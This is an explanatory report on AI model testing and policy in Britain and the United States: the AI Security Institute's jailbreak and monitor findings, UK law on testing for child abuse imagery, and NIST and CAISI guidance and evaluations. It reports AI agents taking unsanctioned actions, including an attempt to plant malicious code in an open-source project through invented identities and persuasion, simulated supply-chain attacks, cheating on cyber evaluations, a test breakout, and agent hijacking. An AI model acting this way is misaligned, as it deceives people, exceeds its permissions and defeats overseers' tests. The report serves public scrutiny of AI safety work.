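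In the automated tests, a second language model marks written answers against experts' marking schemes, and the institute calibrates this marker against human markers. Testers compare the scores with those of people or earlier models. They refine their prompts on separate tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise they would overstate the tested model's ability. Using more computing power for each attempt can raise the score, so a result holds only for the amount of computing power used.

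Companies can give the institute much more access than customers get. In a September 2025 account of its work with the British and American institutes, OpenAI wrote that it had given the British testers helpful-only versions of models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on forbidden content. It also switched off some protections so that they could test the others separately. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of two products, and OpenAI used the reports to make repairs. With this much access, testers can attack a system again after each repair instead of giving a single verdict.

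The institute can't make a developer fix a flaw, delay a release or warn customers after a test. It publishes results on its website, while developers choose what to say about the same tests in their system cards. The detailed testing terms aren't public, so it is unclear how far a developer can hold back a result it dislikes.

### What it has found about safeguards

The institute first published results from its safeguard tests in May 2024, identifying the models only by colours. All the models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even without one.

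The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 models and describes improvement in safeguards. Its best-known safeguard result compares two models released six months apart. Expert red-teamers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly a 40-fold increase.

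Seven hours is enough to deter a casual user but not a determined group with some expertise. The 40-fold improvement comes from two models in one domain, and the time a single successful search takes depends on luck as well as skill, so the result doesn't show that AI safeguards in general improved that much. Developers had put particular effort into protecting biological topics, and defences against other harmful requests were often weaker. Protection also differed greatly between companies, and more capable models weren't reliably better protected.

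CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the experts also got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Narayan was hopeful, telling Computer Weekly that the institute worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Testing has made some models much harder to misuse, but it has not yet made any model fully secure against skilled attackers.

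In February 2026 the institute's researchers announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including filters that had withstood long campaigns by human red-teamers. This makes the expert-hours figure harder to interpret, because if a program can do the searching, the hours a human expert needs no longer show how difficult an attack is. But the method sets off many warnings while it searches, so a company that looks for patterns across an account's requests is more likely to stop it than one that judges each request separately.

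Later in 2026, the AI Security Institute turned to protections that don't depend on the model refusing a request. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch models inside their own systems. In October it tested whether developers can make an open-weight biology model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. This reduced the dangerous ability without much effect on the model's other abilities. But the protection didn't necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can carry out.

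### Three ways of publishing

The institute publishes some results as trends and some as findings about a named model. Since the summer of 2026, it has also published some as reports on its own failures.

| Form | What it identifies | Who can act on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) | Progress across more than 30 models, with the safeguard comparison left anonymous | Governments and researchers who want to know the general direction | A customer can't tell which model is weak |
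| Finding on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | One model and how it compares with its predecessors | OpenAI, its customers and regulators | No comparison with other companies' models |
| Incident report (summer 2026) | Two models, and a failure of the institute's own containment | Other evaluators, developers and Parliament | Test conditions differed from normal use |

Anonymity makes sense for safeguard results while attackers can still exploit the weakness. The case for it is much weaker once the company has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model.

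The finding on GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, was that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on its own initiative more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Naming the model is easier to justify here than for a jailbreak, because the finding is of little use to attackers but very useful to a company about to let the model edit its code. The institute doesn't follow this distinction strictly, since its February research named the Anthropic and OpenAI filters that the automated method had bypassed.

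The institute had seen such an attack outside a simulation two months earlier. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking in order to measure their full ability. eWeek reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. (These counts would rank the two models only if both had a similar number of runs.)

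In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of them to accept the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm from any of the actions.

In April 2026, the institute had already reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. These warnings make giving agents live internet access without tighter controls look like a poor decision.

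Its disclosure was better. The report was public by 6 August, nine days after the last run, and the institute followed it with an account of its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. The government also told Parliament about the case in a September statement on recent accidents with agents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which listed it beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator that asks companies to be candid about their failures is more convincing when it has published its own. But no law required the disclosure, and a later director could decide differently.

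### When Washington asked to go first

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but didn't give it to the institute. The announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to expand access as quickly as possible in coordination with the US government. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to the institute.

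Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The US had already tightened its control over frontier models that summer with a testing order.

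The security argument has some force, since a model that is good at finding software flaws may expose weak points in American networks, and officials would want time to repair them. But if a company allows only a few weeks for testing before launch and US officials use all of that time, British testers get the model on the same day as paying customers and can no longer help fix it before release. Excluding them for security reasons is also odd, since they work for an allied government and had tested earlier models from the same companies.

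On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The break lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that Britain's access depends on Washington's consent as well as the companies'.

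### Should testing be compulsory?

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which MPs from three parties argued for legal powers. They praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute isn't a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

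The committee listed ten gaps in British rules, three of which concern testing directly. The government has no statutory power to get access to a model, nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently, and a developer can release a model without first presenting evidence that it is safe. If a new law gave the government only a right of access, the institute could find a serious flaw and still be unable to stop the company from releasing the model. The MPs therefore also called for a power to stop deployment and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

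The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, raised another problem when he questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An evaluator with statutory powers could at least show a regulator the full evidence, even if the public saw a redacted version.

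Ministers have changed their position on AI legislation several times. The Labour government that took office in 2024 at first agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a statutory basis (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). In July 2025, when an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, the minister stressed that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A year later Narayan declined to rule out legislation, and wrote to Byrne on 23 September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

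Burnham seemed to move closer to the committee's position in November. He proposed four principles for international talks. One was that independent experts should be able to check, possibly from inside the companies, whether developers manage risks effectively. He also quoted a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said it would be counterproductive and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He worried that a legal step could make Britain lose "access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over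 access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Burnham's principle and Reynolds's refusal are compatible if the checks are voluntary or come from an international agreement, but neither would give the institute a power it can use now.

Reynolds warns that companies could choose not to sell a product in Britain under its rules, and that the institute could lose the chance to test models early. The first seems less likely if the testing duty is modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice, which demands more than Britain is considering. But the EU is a much larger market, and a company could more easily give up the British one. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

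The second loss, of access, is harder to dismiss. Companies give the institute unusual access partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If its reports could lead to a ban, companies' lawyers might insist on narrower tests and share only what the law required. But that risk comes from making the institute an enforcer, and Parliament could give enforcement to another body and leave the institute as the tester. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as "a delicate path", as it keeps Britain in touch with the US and China on AI while calls for regulation grow.

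Both sides can cite the September dispute. It showed that the committee was right that goodwill doesn't guarantee access. But a British law might not have helped, because a company facing a British demand and an American request to wait would probably have followed the American request. A rule for AI sold in Britain also wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The EU's experience gives only limited support to the case for a law, since its AI Office also struggled to get access to some models and has had little time to show whether its new powers work.

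On balance, the committee has the better case on models sold in Britain, because a right of access would protect the institute if a company lost interest in cooperating. But Britain will need American agreement for models that a company hasn't yet offered there, whatever British law requires, so the government's case is stronger on those.

Ministers may already be seeking part of such a right. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment far more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.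 The amendment's practical reach will depend on secondary legislation, and the government has promised to consult the industry on it.

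## The UK law on testing models for child abuse imagery

In Britain it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, even if a computer generated it. A tester who checks whether a model can produce such images may therefore commit a crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed in April 2026, lets the government authorise testers and give them a defence to prosecution, but only through further regulations. Ministers don't appear to have made any by early December.

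### The legal trap

The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, however they are made. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, AI-generated abuse images will most likely fall into this category.

Suppose a tester sends an image generator 500 requests for abuse images and it refuses 490 of them. A 2% failure rate would be ordinary for most hazards, but under UK law the tester may have committed a crime with each of the 10 images the generator produced. Keeping those images as evidence, or sending them to the engineers who could fix the fault, may be further crimes.

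Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. A developer could argue that its test helped to prevent crime, which is a defence to some of these offences, but it would have to prove this in court after being charged. Few company lawyers would accept that risk. In the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. It added that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

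### What developers can test without making the images

Developers can still collect indirect evidence by testing separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but these tests don't show how often its safeguards would stop it.

Another method is to search the training data for abuse images and remove them. The usual tool is hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material, so it misses images that nobody has catalogued. A model trained on clean data may still be able to produce abuse images, because image generators can combine what they learned from separate pictures.

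Developers can also test the filter that reads users' requests while the image generator is switched off. This shows which requests the filter blocks, but not what the model would generate from the rest, including any illegal images that result from requests that look harmless.

Removing a model's ability to make sexual images of anyone makes it much less likely to produce them of children, so the developer has less need to test for this directly. The legal barrier to testing matters most for models that allow adult sexual content and for open-weight models, whose users can remove the filters.

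### What the Act allows

The government announced its scheme on 12 November 2025, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, had just said that its reports of AI-generated material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426. The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse material. According to the minister's letter to the opposition (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*), the amendment extended this power to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

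The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255*, the two sections on testing took effect on 29 June. They leave most practical questions to ministers.

| Question | What the Act settles | What it leaves to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test? | Only people authorised by the Secretary of State | The criteria and the choice of testers |
| What may they test? | Whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and whether any technology could be used to create it | Limits on particular tests |
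| Which offences can the defence cover? | A list that includes abuse images, tools for making them, abuse manuals, extreme pornography and intimate images | Changes to the list, with Parliament's approval |
| What happens to the material? | Nothing specific | Rules on storage, access and deletion |
| What must testers report, and to whom? | Nothing specific | Any duty to report results, leaks or victims |
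| What if a tester breaks the conditions? | Ministers may create offences punishable by a fine | Whether to do so, and when to suspend or withdraw permission |

The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could also authorise government staff. A press report republished by the IWF, *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools’ ability* (2025), says the tests would cover both chatbots and image generators.

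The government also planned to set up a group of experts to work out how to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The group's advice could fill the gaps in the table, but only the regulations or the conditions of each authorisation would bind testers.

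Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Until then, the Act gives testers no defence, so a developer that ran the 500-request test today would face much the same legal risk as before.

### Grok and the cost of finding out late

According to widespread reports, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 to create undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Grok is built into X, Elon Musk's social network, so users could make and share images in the same place. The reports were based on images that were already circulating, so they came too late to protect the people in them.

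Governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). The UK's privacy regulator also started an investigation (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). Later in January, the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*).

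Ofcom had opened its own investigation on 12 January. On 3 February it said the investigation didn't include xAI, and that the law limited what it could do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could investigate only whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network. Later that month Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, which Digital Policy Alert lists for February and March.

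According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content so that it could move faster. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but this wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

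The Grok case shows how much harm can follow when safeguards against illegal images fail on a large platform, but not that the legal limits on testing were to blame. A developer can lawfully test whether a model will undress an adult using photographs of consenting adults, and that test might have revealed much of the problem. xAI would have to say what it tested before release, and Ofcom's investigation doesn't cover the company.

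### What the Online Safety Act asks of services

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services more than to models. Since March 2025, services where users share content have had to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them. They must also take proportionate steps to prevent users from seeing child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, and to remove such images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to have the service blocked.

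Ofcom does not mention red-teaming or any other model test in the duties it lists in the X case. It is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). A platform that adds an image generator could hardly assess the risk properly without knowing what the generator will produce. If Ofcom decides that X's assessment was inadequate for this reason, the risk assessment duty would indirectly require platforms to test such tools or demand test results from the developer.

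Standalone chatbots are harder to fit into the Act. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Doocey cited the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. He argued that chatbots don't trigger the duties on illegal content because they have no intent. On this view, the same words could be illegal if they came from a person but not if they came from a chatbot. The 2026 Act's new provisions on chatbots, which the law firm Wiggin discusses in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, came after the Grok reports.

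On 16 November 2026, Ofcom issued stricter codes for services. Pornography sites will have to use hash matching, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Large platforms will also have to look for abuse images that are not in any database, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026). This duty matters more for AI, because a newly generated image has no match in a database. The codes should take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They can limit the spread of abuse images, but only testing a model can show beforehand that it will generate them.

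### Testers in the United States and the EU

American law is less strict than UK law about wholly synthetic images. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference for forensic investigators. In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects some computer-made sexual images of children if they are not obscene and no real child was involved. But federal law still bans obscene images and images of identifiable children, and a tester can't know whether an image will be protected or banned until the model has produced it.

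US federal law gives a narrow defence against a possession charge to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might protect a tester who gets an illegal image by accident, but it wouldn't protect one who sends 500 requests to measure a failure rate.

In the EU, each country writes its own criminal law within limits set by a 2011 directive. The directive lets countries provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes, so a test might be lawful in one country and criminal in another. The AI Act's testing duty gives testers no defence to these national offences. With a British authorisation, a tester would at least know in advance whether a test was lawful. But the authorisation would apply only under UK law, so a company with engineers in London and California would have to keep the test, and any images it produced, in Britain.

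### Objections to authorised testing

Some campaigners complain that the scheme is voluntary. One, quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, wanted a "mandatory duty" on developers. When an MP asked about compulsory testing shortly after the Grok reports, Narayan replied that "no option is off the table" but promised nothing. A duty would make little sense before the regulations exist, since it would require companies to risk prosecution. Once they do exist, the campaigners' case is strong, at least for image generators offered to the public, because a legal defence helps careful developers that were afraid to test but doesn't make careless ones do so.

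A more basic worry is that the scheme permits people to create abuse images. Some could resemble real children, and a leak would do harm. In its memorandum, the Home Office cites the risk of a tester seriously breaching safety conditions as the reason for having a power to create new offences. Good conditions could reduce the danger, for example by requiring a program to classify each image, record the result and delete the image at once, so that few people ever saw one. Automated classifiers make mistakes, however, so someone would still have to check a sample. Testing also produces a tiny number of images compared with what offenders produce. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

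Testing before release also can't stop offenders from altering a model afterwards. They train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the altered models. The government's answer is a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a model adapted to produce abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. The defence would let authorised testers examine such a model without committing that offence. They could also check an open-weight model before its release to see how easily it can be adapted.

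Ministers will have wide discretion over who can test models. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, and testers may have to pay fees, which could exclude small charities and academics. A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why Scottish ministers wouldn't have to consent to regulations on matters within their powers. The UK government replied that separate regimes could create legal uncertainty for testers and that a consent requirement could cause delays. Those are fair reasons for a single scheme, but they don't justify leaving the selection criteria unpublished. Published criteria would let a rejected charity see whether ministers had applied them fairly.

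The regulations will also need to settle who sees the results. Publishing failure rates for named products could help offenders choose which to use, but a developer could ignore results that nobody else saw. It would be safer to send the full results to the developer and Ofcom, and to tell the public which models were tested and whether the developer has fixed the faults.

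## US federal guidance and testing agreements from 2023 to 2026

No US federal law requires developers to red-team a generative AI model. The government came closest to requiring it in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs federal agencies, and any later president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one in January 2025. Since then the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and on agreements that let a small government centre test companies' models.

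### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". These flaws include discriminatory replies, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that security specialists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean simulating a real attack on an organisation's defences. The order's definition could also cover tests that don't involve an attack.

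The order's reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be changed to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model with strong safeguards still fell under the definition, which makes sense because a jailbreak could bypass them. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

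Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and who held the model's weights. They also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the standards agency NIST, and what they had done to improve the results. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

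The clause required companies to report test results but didn't require them to run tests. A company that had never tested its model for biological risk had no results to report, while a competitor that had done so had to disclose every bad result. The reports went to the government, and the clause didn't require anyone to publish them.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. This let him impose it within 90 days and without a vote in Congress, but his successor could remove it just as easily. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, now marks the order as defunct.

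The duty to report red-team results ended with the order, but NIST's guidance and the government's testing agreements with companies continued because they were voluntary. The guidance on misuse was still a draft at the time, so the reporting duty ended before the testing standard it was designed around was finished.

### What NIST asks of red-teamers

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order, NIST published the final version of its generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1), according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile lists the main risks of generative AI and suggests actions for each. It accepts red teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI model that generates attacks. Ordinary users may notice failures that come up in daily use, while a virologist can tell whether an answer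 about viruses is actually dangerous.

The profile recommends that testers know the field and the social setting in which people will use the model, and notes that a varied team is likely to find more flaws. It also recommends that people who run red-teaming exercises not be directly involved in developing the same model. A colleague from another department would qualify, whereas the EU's Code of Practice generally calls for evaluators from outside the company. The profile suggests giving the results to the people who approve a release, but it doesn't require a company to publish them or to report an attack success rate.

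The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, is narrower and deals with deliberate misuse of the most capable models. It recommends that developers anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure the relevant abilities, have red teams attack the safeguards, and manage the risk before release. The red teams should understand the threat and be independent of the people who built the model. Developers should also record their methods and results and be open about the remaining risk.

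The practices in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* are voluntary. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the draft's added detail on timing and on companies elsewhere in the supply chain. But it wanted five changes, the first on risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a company should act. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

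NIST's later work includes a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, meant to make benchmark results more valid, open and repeatable. NIST has also published a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, which argues that evaluators should state the assumptions behind their analysis, and another on practice after a model's release. Alexandra Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on data that outsiders cannot see.

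Three documents followed in the autumn, all using "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The first, from NIST and two security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that happen while a company trains or tests AI agents. It is aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken out of such a test three months earlier. The second, which NIST (2026) announced in November, gives names to the known types of attack on AI systems and the defences against them. The third, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than without.

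| Document | Subject | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI, including advice on red-teaming | Final, July 2024 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of the most capable models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 |
| Incident practices | Accidents during training and testing of agents | Published in October 2026 |
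| NIST SP 2400-102e2026 | Attacks on AI systems and defences | Draft; comments due by 18 December 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Draft; comments due by 22 February 2027 |

Developers can ignore the federal guidance and testing agreements without penalty. But government purchasing could give companies that want federal contracts a commercial reason to do well on the tests, since NIST has agreed to help the agency that buys for the federal government evaluate AI models when it buys them.

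### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Lutnick wanted a place where companies could have their models checked, but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Almost all of its published work carries the name CAISI.

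The word "safety" disappeared from the centre's name in 2025, and its tasks changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* narrows its focus to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and doesn't list abusive or hateful content. It also adds the tasks of comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The government's main tester of American models must therefore also oppose some foreign rules on them, which could include testing rules like the EU's.

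### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

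The agreements let government staff test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet available to the public. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as OpenAI has done for the British institute.

Experts from other parts of government can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons specialist can judge a model's answer against information that no private evaluator may see. But a result based on secret information may also have to stay secret, even from most of the engineers who would need to fix the problem.

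NIST says the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no power to delay a release and no promise to publish. The figure of 40 evaluations shows that companies take part, but it doesn't show how many models they held back, how long each test lasted or whether any result changed a release.

The centre also has few resources for the job. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think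 closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

### The DeepSeek report

CAISI publishes far more about Chinese models than about American ones. Its best-known evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025 and covered R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

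CAISI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaking with overtly malicious requests disguised using one common technique. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The hijacking test measured how often AI agents follow an attacker's instructions, such as those in an email they are reading, instead of their user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on leading American models. NIST's summary gives only this ratio, so readers can't tell how serious the danger is. The rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 96% and 8%.

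CAISI also reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The most obvious objection is that CAISI had an interest in the result. The AI Action Plan had asked it to study Chinese models, and Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A gap as large as 94% to 8% is unlikely to come from small choices in the method, but CAISI's interest is still a reason for outsiders to repeat the tests, which is difficult because some of the benchmarks are private.

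The jailbreak figure is also less informative than it seems. It comes from a single technique, and a different one might have worked better on the American models. A model can also agree to help and then give vague or wrong advice, so a response isn't necessarily useful to a criminal. Anyone who runs DeepSeek on their own computers can remove its refusals altogether, so its resistance to jailbreaks matters mainly to businesses that build a product on it and want to control what their customers can do.

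The finding on cost is harder to reconcile with what buyers do. In a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed cost among the main reasons American companies adopt them, and said that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at that price. CAISI's comparison used only one American model and a set of benchmarks, so the 35% figure does not establish a general price difference. Companies may also save money by running and adapting an open-weight model themselves.

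### How CAISI tests Chinese models now

In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. NIST reports that V4 Pro scored 74% on a public set of software problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private software test, they scored 44% and 78%. The private test may simply be harder, but a public test can also overstate the ability of a model whose training data contained the answers, which is why private test questions matter.

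CAISI's most recent detailed report on a Chinese model's safeguards is *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its work on 8 July, and NIST published the report on 17 July. The test design is better than the one described in NIST's summary of the DeepSeek report. For hacking requests, CAISI used 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and counted the results from the one that worked best on each model, so a model couldn't look safe just because the testers had picked the wrong attack. It also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained.

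GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even under the best jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks that were not worded in an openly malicious way. A test made up only of obviously criminal questions would not have revealed this. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. CAISI checked whether the biology answers were detailed, but not whether they were correct.

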